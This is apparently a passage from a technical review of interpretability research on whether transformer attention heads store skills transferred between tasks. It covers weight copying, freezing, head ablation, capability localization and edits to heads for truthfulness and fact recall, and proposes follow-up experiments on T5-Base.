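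Friedemann and colleagues also found that too much training on the first task can hurt. After 6,000 steps on nested brackets of 32 types, copying everything reduced the error on molecules by 10.6% compared with a random start. After 24,000 steps, it increased the error by 2.9%, although the model had become nearly perfect at brackets. When they copied only attention, both bracket tasks still helped at the largest number of steps. They think the feed-forward layers had become too specialised.

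An and colleagues saw the reverse in T5-Base: transfer to task B kept improving long after accuracy on task A had levelled off. One reason may be that T5-Base started from general pretraining and trained at a much lower learning rate, so its feed-forward layers had less opportunity to specialise. Researchers trying to find where a rule is stored should test several checkpoints from the first task, because the best component to copy may change during training.

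### What copied attention weights need around them

A failed attempt to copy attention weights doesn't prove that they hold nothing useful, because resetting the rest of the model changes their inputs.

Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, show how large this effect can be. They first trained models to fill in missing parts of a dataset, then trained them to classify the same data. One task was to recognise photographs from a sequence of pixels, and another was PathFinder, a puzzle about whether a curve joins two points. The table gives accuracy in percent over five seeds:

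| Copied weights | Photographs | PathFinder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| Attention | 53.2 | 68.6 |
| Attention and embeddings | 57.8 | 70.9 |
| Attention, embeddings and normalisation | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Feed-forward layers, embeddings and normalisation | 49.5 | 66.9 |
| All | 72.1 | 85.0 |

On photographs, copying only the attention weights gives 13% of the benefit of copying all the weights. Copying the embeddings and normalisation as well raises this to 97%. Adding them to the feed-forward layers instead has no benefit, so they seem to help by giving attention the kind of inputs it was trained on. Copying more weights can also lower accuracy. When the normalisation wasn't copied, adding the feed-forward layers to attention and the embeddings reduced accuracy on photographs from 57.8% to 50.3%.

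In single-layer models, where no earlier layer can distort the inputs to attention, Coser and colleagues traced the gain to the query and key weights alone.

The usefulness of copied attention weights also depends on how the model computes attention. In *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) copied the query, key and value weights of ordinary vision transformers into models with linear attention, which takes less computation and doesn't use the usual exponential formula. Across several versions of linear attention, the copied weights gave no reliable advantage over random ones. Copying them raised accuracy on the ImageNet photographs from 79.6% to 79.8% in one version and lowered it from 82.2% to 81.0% in another. Copying the feed-forward layers provided most of the benefit of pretraining. The molecular model uses linear attention in both stages, so its attention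 weights avoid this mismatch.

Copying the attention patterns themselves (the numbers $a_{ij}$) avoids the dependence on inputs. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, ran each image through a pretrained model and gave its patterns to a second model, which learned everything else from random weights. The second model reached 85.1% on ImageNet, compared with 83.0% for a model trained from scratch and 85.7% for fine-tuning all the pretrained weights. The patterns alone therefore recovered 78% of the gain from pretraining. When the first model was untrained, the second reached only 72.7%, so the quality of the patterns matters.

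The experiment shows that the second model mostly needed information about which positions to combine, but it doesn't show that pretraining stores this information in the attention weights. The attention pattern in the last layer also depends on the feed-forward weights in every earlier layer, and the pretrained model still had all of those.

The patterns were also less useful when they came from a model pretrained on different data. Using patterns from a model pretrained on COCO, another collection of photographs, Li and colleagues got 83.1% accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as training from scratch. Fine-tuning that model's weights, which unlike the copied patterns could adapt to the new photographs, gave 85.2%.

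### When attention carries the skill, and whether T5-Base is similar

Attention most clearly carries the transferred skill when the first task teaches the model which positions to combine and the second task needs the same combinations. Copying, reversing and tracking a stack all require a model to find a particular earlier symbol, as does retrieval. The copied attention also has to suit the rest of the model. It can be useless when the inputs change too much, as in the multilayer models of Coser and colleagues, or harmful when the new task needs other positions, as may have happened with reversed addition.

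It probably also matters that training on the second task alone does little to improve attention. When Coser and colleagues trained models from scratch on photographs, freezing all attention weights at random values raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.5%. Since learning from labels made so little use of attention, even a modest improvement in it could have a large effect. On PathFinder, by contrast, freezing attention at random values reduced accuracy to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

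The order of training is the main reason to be careful about applying these results to large pretrained models. Jiang, Lee, Friedemann and their colleagues all trained their models on abstract data first and realistic data later, while An and colleagues did the reverse. Their T5-Base had already trained on a huge amount of text before it trained on task A, so its attention heads could probably already match and copy symbols. Task A might have improved those heads further, or it might have trained the feed-forward layers to use the information that attention already supplied.

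The small size of the retrieval models, which have only about 6,000 weights in their layers, is less of a concern because Lee and colleagues also found attention to be the most important component to keep in a model with 1.6 billion weights. An and colleagues' finding that freezing attention helped T5-Base more than freezing feed-forward layers also suggests that attention matters more, though it comes from two layers and one word list.

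Selective transfer could test T5-Base directly if researchers changed one detail. Random resets would destroy what the model learned from general text, so they should return components to their values from just before task A. The low learning rate on task A means that old and new components should still fit together fairly well. Three starting points for task B would be enough:

1. Attention from after task A, with feed-forward layers from before it.
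2. Feed-forward layers from after task A, with attention from before it.
3. Both from before task A.

All three starting points would keep the embeddings and normalisation from after task A, so the third would show whether these carry the rule on their own. Fine-tuning and testing with the same six combinations of word list and seed that An and colleagues used would take about 300 GPU-hours. If the first starting point scored close to T5-Base's usual 88% on deeply nested sentences, and the other two scored close to the 23% it reaches after task B alone, that would be strong evidence that attention carried the rule. If the first two both scored well, each kind of layer would hold enough of the rule for the other to be relearned. If neither did, the rule would depend on the two together. Finding out whether the finished model still relies on the copied heads would require removing them, as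 other researchers have done after training on formal languages.

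## Removing or editing attention heads after training

Ablation is done on a finished model, unlike freezing and copying, which are done before or during training. Researchers remove a component and, without further training, measure how much worse the model does. Because the other weights cannot adjust, a large drop shows that the model was using the component on those test examples. An and colleagues saw such a drop when they removed their 36 abstract heads from T5-Base.

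An attention head normally computes a weighted average $z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ at position $i$ and adds $W_O z_i$ to the residual stream. Zero ablation replaces this output with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with $W_O \bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the average of $z_i$ over many texts. Later layers may depend on a head's average output, so zeroing it can harm the model's performance even if the head carries no useful information about the text. Mean ablation keeps that average and removes only the part that varies.

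Either way, the test measures use, which can come apart from storage in both directions.

### Heads that a rule needs but that don't hold it

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on sentences designed to catch models that only look for shared words. For example, "The doctor advised the president" doesn't imply "The president advised the doctor". Accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off early in fine-tuning, but the model didn't begin to get the tricky ones right until much later.

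They then looked for small sets of heads that could do the task with the others ablated. They gave each head a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its output remains. With the model's weights frozen, they trained these numbers to reproduce the full model's predictions, using a penalty to push most of them to zero. They ran this search 12 times at each of two set sizes. The smaller sets still scored about 75% on ordinary examples but failed almost all the tricky ones.

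Nine heads appeared in every set at both sizes. Four of them attend between words that occur in both sentences, and most of the others do something equally simple, such as attending to the previous word. By themselves, these nine heads support only the word-matching shortcut, yet removing them from the full model sharply reduced accuracy on the tricky sentences. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that heads that develop later use the output of these nine to compute something more sophisticated.

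An ablation ranking for the tricky sentences would therefore give high scores to heads that don't hold the rule. The same could be true of T5-Base. A head with a high DPC might mark where each clause begins, while weights elsewhere use this information to order the output.

### Heads with backups

A head can also hold a rule yet seem unimportant because other heads can take over its role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures this effect in GPT-2 small, where three of the 144 heads are mainly responsible for completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier research had identified eight backups for them. When the study ranked heads by removing them one at a time from the intact model, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When it first removed the three main heads and then ranked the rest by how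 much more important each had become, the figure rose to 94%.

Removing the 36 abstract heads from T5-Base and ranking the other 396 again would take little compute and could reveal backup heads that An and colleagues' ranking missed.

A head can also become more important without being a spare copy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines the same name-completion task and finds heads that counteract the main heads' contribution even when no heads have been removed. Removing the main heads weakens this opposition, which reduces the damage and looks like repair. Earlier work it cites also attributes some of the apparent repair to layer normalisation, which rescales whatever remains in the residual stream.

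A head's attention pattern doesn't reliably show how important the head is. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes heads with clear patterns that turned out to be dispensable and heads with obscure patterns that turned out to be critical. It also describes a safer procedure, which is to remove the least important head, measure the importance of the remaining heads again, and repeat.

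### Heads from a bracket language in a model of English

The ablation experiment that comes closest to testing reuse across tasks is by Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. They trained a 160-million-weight Pythia model from scratch, first on strings of brackets and then on English web text. The strings had 64 types of bracket, and pairs could cross instead of nesting. The test had four steps:

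1. Train the model on brackets.
2. Use the search method of Bhaskar and colleagues to find the half of the attention heads that best predicts bracket strings when the other half is mean-ablated.
3. Put all the heads back and train the whole model on English.
4. Ablate the half that the bracket task didn't need, and test the model on English. Compare the result with keeping random sets of the same size and with keeping only the other half.

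The main test of grammar was BLiMP, which pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "Diane watched Alan" and "Diane screamed Alan". The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. With only the heads from the bracket task, the model did better than with the random sets of heads, both on BLiMP and at predicting English text, with a p-value far below 0.001. It did poorly with only the other half of the heads. The bracket heads alone did not match the full model, so the model also relies on heads outside this set for English.

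This design avoids two weaknesses of the head ranking in T5-Base. Hu and colleagues chose the heads before the second task began, using only data from the first task, so the sentences in the final test could not have influenced the choice. The model also started from random weights, so anything its heads could do with brackets came from training on brackets, not from earlier pretraining.

But the experiment identifies only heads, not the weights within them that matter. Training on English could change every weight in the chosen heads, and it lasted 20 times as long as the 500 steps of bracket training that worked best. The heads may have kept a rule for matching openings with closings, or they may have been the first to develop strong outputs, and training on English built on them because they were already there. Freezing the chosen heads during the English stage would help distinguish these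 explanations, since only the first implies that the weights learned from brackets would remain useful.

Training on brackets raised the average BLiMP score from 71.0% to 71.8%, a gain within the spread between runs. Since a model trained without brackets is nearly as good at grammar, English alone would probably have taught the model most of what the chosen heads contribute to BLiMP. The evidence for transfer is stronger for predicting text, where bracket training let Hu and colleagues reach the same loss with 33% fewer tokens in a model with one billion weights.

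A contrast task would help too. Hu and colleagues trained other copies of the model on strings that repeat themselves, such as 123123, which made those copies slightly worse at predicting English. If the heads for that task were also crucial for English, the result would have little to do with matching brackets. The search should also be repeated several times. When Bhaskar and colleagues kept half of BERT's components, the sets from different runs all scored within about 3 points of the full model on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on one kind of tricky sentence ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

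#### The exception for morphology

About 27% of BLiMP tests morphology (the forms of words), and the rest tests syntax and meaning. Keeping only the bracket heads lowered the morphology score much more than the score on the rest. This fits the idea that models learn structure from brackets, since brackets have no word forms to learn.

However, bracket training improved morphology. It raised the full model's score on irregular forms from 87.9% to 92.1%. It lowered the score from 70.5% to 68.9% on sentences where a word appears away from its normal position, as in many questions, even though brackets would be expected to teach such long-distance links. Hu and colleagues call the improvement in morphology a second-order effect. Having some heads ready for structure may leave others free to learn word forms sooner. Whatever the cause, a benefit from task A can show up in heads that task A didn't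 need, so finding the heads behind an improvement on task B isn't the same as finding what the model learned from task A.

#### More specific controls

Random heads are a fairly weak control, since many heads do little. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) uses a stricter one. Its model learns to transform sentences according to a prefix that describes how to treat each grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. Some heads consistently look up the instruction for a particular relation. For many relations, blocking the corresponding heads from attending to the prefix lowered accuracy. Blocking random heads or heads that look up instructions for other relations had very little effect, so the damage depends on which relation's instruction a head looks up.

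For T5-Base, the equivalent test would compare the abstract heads with heads that matter equally for a different rule. There may be many such groups. *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* compares the parts of five language models that ten tasks depend on, and finds little overlap even between different grammar tasks. If that holds more widely, the useful half of the Pythia heads may consist of small groups used for different tasks, with no single group handling all of the model's grammar.

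### Heads that one ability depends on

Larger models also have small groups of heads that particular abilities depend on. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, studied six Llama and Qwen models with between 512 and 1,920 heads each. Testing every head separately would be slow, so they removed many small random groups of heads and fitted

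$$\text{score}_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_h \Phi_{ih}\, x_h$$

where $\Phi_{ih}$ is 1 if run $i$ removed head $h$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_h$ estimates how removing head $h$ changes the score. The fitting method pushes most of the $x_h$ to zero, which makes 100 to 200 runs enough for nearly every task. They then zero-ablated the five heads with the most negative values. The table gives the change in percentage points on school-level maths problems and on short programming problems, with the change on four general tests in brackets:

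| Model | Five maths heads removed | Five coding heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −40.6 (−1.0) | −11.7 (−0.7) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −40.8 (−1.3) | −10.4 (−1.0) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −22.8 (−1.0) | −6.9 (−1.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | −23.3 (−0.2) | −36.0 (−2.2) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −60.5 (−1.0) | −34.9 (−3.7) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −31.7 (−0.7) | −49.0 (−1.8) |

Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score on the maths problems by 6 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Mean ablation of the maths heads gave nearly the same result as zero ablation, a drop of 36.3 points.

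These heads clearly matter for maths, but they may not store much of the mathematical skill. Two heads account for most of the drop in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work found that one of them tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing them could therefore stop the model from adding because it can't find the numbers, even if the addition itself happens elsewhere. Bair and colleagues describe their heads as necessary but not sufficient, because in preliminary experiments the models did badly when most of the other heads were missing.

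Bair and colleagues also found heads whose removal harms performance on almost every task. Removing a single head in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered the average on maths by 81 points, on code by 63 and on the general tests by 38. The model often repeated a single sentence on maths problems, and on one of the two coding tests it gave the same program for every problem. A ranking based only on maths would put this head at the top. They filtered out such heads by checking other tasks, which has much the same purpose as the subtraction in DPC.

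Some heads seem to handle a particular task format. In the two smallest Llama models, removing one head reduced accuracy on two multiple-choice knowledge exams to 25%, the level expected from guessing, but left scores on other language tests largely unaffected. The two exams share a format, although they cover different subjects. The abstract heads in T5-Base could similarly handle the output notation that tasks A and B share.

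The method assumes that the effects of removing several heads add up, and treats everything else as noise. It can therefore miss pairs of heads that compensate for each other, where removing either head has little effect but removing both has a large one.

### Heads whose removal helps

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, asked the opposite question: does a model have heads that make it worse at a task? They used three models with about 3 billion weights and between 576 and 672 heads. For each task, they removed every head in turn, kept the ten whose removal helped most, and tried all 175 combinations of up to three of them. They then fixed the best combination and measured its effect on new examples. Accuracy in percent, before and after removal, was:

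| Test | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| Sentence completion | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| Programming | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

Some of these gains are small enough to be noise, such as Qwen's improvement of 14 questions out of 1,000 in arithmetic. But all 12 results are positive, which would happen by luck about once in 4,000 tries if each score were equally likely to rise or fall. A gain of 13 points for SmolLM3 is also hard to explain as noise.

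Nguyen and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can produce such a head in a simplified model. The model predicts $w_0U + w_1V + w_2W$, where $U$, $V$ and $W$ are each −1 or 1 at random. In one task, the model sees $U$ and $V$, and the right answer is $bV$. In the other, it sees $U$ and $W$, and the right answer is $aU + cW$. The average squared errors are

$$R_1 = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_2 = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2$$

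The best value of $w_0$ is $0$ for the first task and $a$ for the second. Training on both equally gives $w_0 = a/2$, which leaves an error of $a^2/4$ on each.

The model has three heads, and each coefficient is the sum of contributions from all of them. When the initial weights are very small, each coefficient ends up almost entirely in one head, which is equally likely to be any of the three. The head that gets $w_0$ has neither of the other coefficients with probability $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$. In that case, removing it cuts the error on the first task to about zero, even though training had already found the best overall compromise, and raises the error on the second to about $a^2$.

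Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that this happens in SmolLM3. Their model also has fixed features that real heads would have to learn. But the proof does suggest another explanation for An and colleagues' gain from freezing. Task B's training sentences are all shallow, so fine-tuning might teach some heads a shortcut that works only for shallow sentences. Freezing those heads would stop them from learning the shortcut, which would raise the score on deep sentences even if the heads stored nothing from task A.

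To test this, researchers could reset the 36 heads to their parameters from before task A and freeze them while the model trains on task B. Freezing the reset heads should still help if freezing mainly blocks a shortcut, but should do harm if the heads hold a rule from A.

### Editing heads chosen for truthfulness

Researchers also try to confirm a location by editing it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows why changing a few heads can make a model more truthful without proving that truthfulness is stored in those heads.

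They studied Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, using questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's output whether an answer was truthful. They picked the 16 heads whose classifiers were most accurate. The first kind of edit adds a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head:

$$r \;\to\; r + \alpha \sum_{h \in S} W_h \theta_h$$

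Here $r$ is the residual stream, $S$ is the set of heads to edit in the layer, $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$, $\theta_h$ points from the head's average output on untruthful answers to its average output on truthful ones, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. They scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two scores. Editing the chosen heads worked much better than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$).

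This comparison favours the chosen heads, because the choice of heads and the edit are both based on the same outputs. If a classifier can't separate truthful from untruthful answers at a head, that head's vector $\theta_h$ will be mostly noise. A random head may therefore do badly because its edit is poor, even if a better edit to the same head would work.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the edit directly to make truthful answers more likely than untruthful ones:

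$$r \;\to\; r + (a \cdot o) \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and training sets the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. With this edit, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as training the output matrices of every layer without restricting the edit to particular heads. But the random sets often did just as well as the chosen ones. They then tried 24 single heads, picked at random, and five of them were enough by themselves. None of the five had an accurate classifier.

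The trained edit writes to the residual stream only through the selected heads, but its strength depends on $a \cdot o$, which includes every head in the layer. The strength of an edit at a random head could therefore depend on more useful information from other heads. Restricting $a$ to the selected heads as well would make the test stricter. I would still expect many heads to work, because making a model more truthful on these questions may need little more than a constant push in the right direction, and any head with a suitable output matrix could provide that.

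### When the choice of heads matters

Other editing experiments do find an advantage for chosen heads. The method of Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, has two training stages, and the original weights stay frozen in both. The first learns how much to scale each number in every head's output, and the heads with the largest changes go on to the second stage. That stage learns a fixed vector to add to the output of each selected head. They selected 3% of the heads, between 16 and 48 depending on the model, and used at most 500 training examples per task. The table gives accuracy in percent for random heads and then for chosen heads:

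| Task | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 55.2, 60.5 | 46.6, 58.1 | 54.3, 56.7 |
| Reasoning from an altered fact | 65.2, 69.4 | 71.9, 73.4 | 67.1, 76.2 |
| Family relationships | 86.0, 86.7 | 88.0, 89.7 | 90.7, 89.7 |

Using the chosen heads gave an average score of 73.4%, compared with 69.4% for random heads. The choice of heads made little difference for family relationships, where random heads did slightly better in the largest model. For truthful answers, using heads chosen for a different task lowered the score by up to 10 points and was sometimes worse than using random heads.

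These results don't necessarily contradict Wang and Veitch's, because the two studies measured different things. The truthfulness scores in the table come from multiple-choice questions, whereas Wang and Veitch found that random heads matched their chosen heads when Alpaca-7B wrote its own answers. On multiple-choice questions, they also saw a slight advantage for their chosen heads. The edits differ too, since a fixed vector can compensate for a badly placed head in fewer ways than an edit whose strength varies with the text.

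Yin and colleagues first select heads where a small change improves performance on the task, so it isn't surprising that small changes to those heads improve performance. The result is useful for adapting a model efficiently, but it is weaker evidence about where the original model stored its knowledge.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two kinds of location directly, using feed-forward layers and 652 facts that the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J knew. To locate a fact such as the country that Paris is in, they added noise to the token vectors for "Paris", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original feed-forward outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the lost probability came back:

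$$\frac{p(\text{noise, layers restored}) - p(\text{noise})}{p(\text{no noise}) - p(\text{noise})}$$

A value near 1 suggests that those layers carry the fact. They also edited one feed-forward matrix at a time to make the model give a false answer, and checked whether the edits worked better in those layers.

Edits were not more successful in the layers where the fact had been located. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the fact's location and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this to 94.8%.

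Part of the reason may be that this editing method works almost anywhere. Its average success was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for a fact's location to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and the location never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit in one layer can override what another layer supplies.

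### What carries over to freezing

The success of edits at random heads doesn't predict that freezing random heads would improve performance on task B. A random head in Alpaca-7B became useful because training gave it a direction that made answers more truthful. Freezing a random head in T5-Base only stops it from changing, so it can help only by preserving what the head already holds or by preventing it from learning something else.

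The lesson about weak comparisons does apply to freezing. The 16 chosen heads in Alpaca-7B looked special until Wang and Veitch improved the edit for every set of heads, and the abstract heads in T5-Base might likewise lose their advantage at better learning rates. Hase and colleagues also propose that a change in one layer can override what another layer supplies. If so, fine-tuning can alter the model's behaviour even when the weights that hold a rule stay frozen, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a failure to improve after freezing.

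Ablation results apply only partly to freezing. If removing a head makes no difference even after researchers remove its possible backups, freezing it is unlikely to protect anything the model uses. But a head the model depends on heavily may still have to adapt to new symbols, and the bracket heads in Pythia remained trainable throughout the training on English.

The bracket experiment would still be worth repeating with T5-Base. Researchers would find the heads that task A needs for deep sentences, train the whole model on B, then keep only those heads and test it on new deep sentences. They should also run the same search on T5-Base from before task A, using ordinary text, to identify heads important for language in general. Since ablation needs no further training, each additional random set would take one pass over the test sentences, compared with about 17 GPU-hours in a freezing experiment.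 Researchers could therefore test hundreds of random sets, matched by sub-layer.
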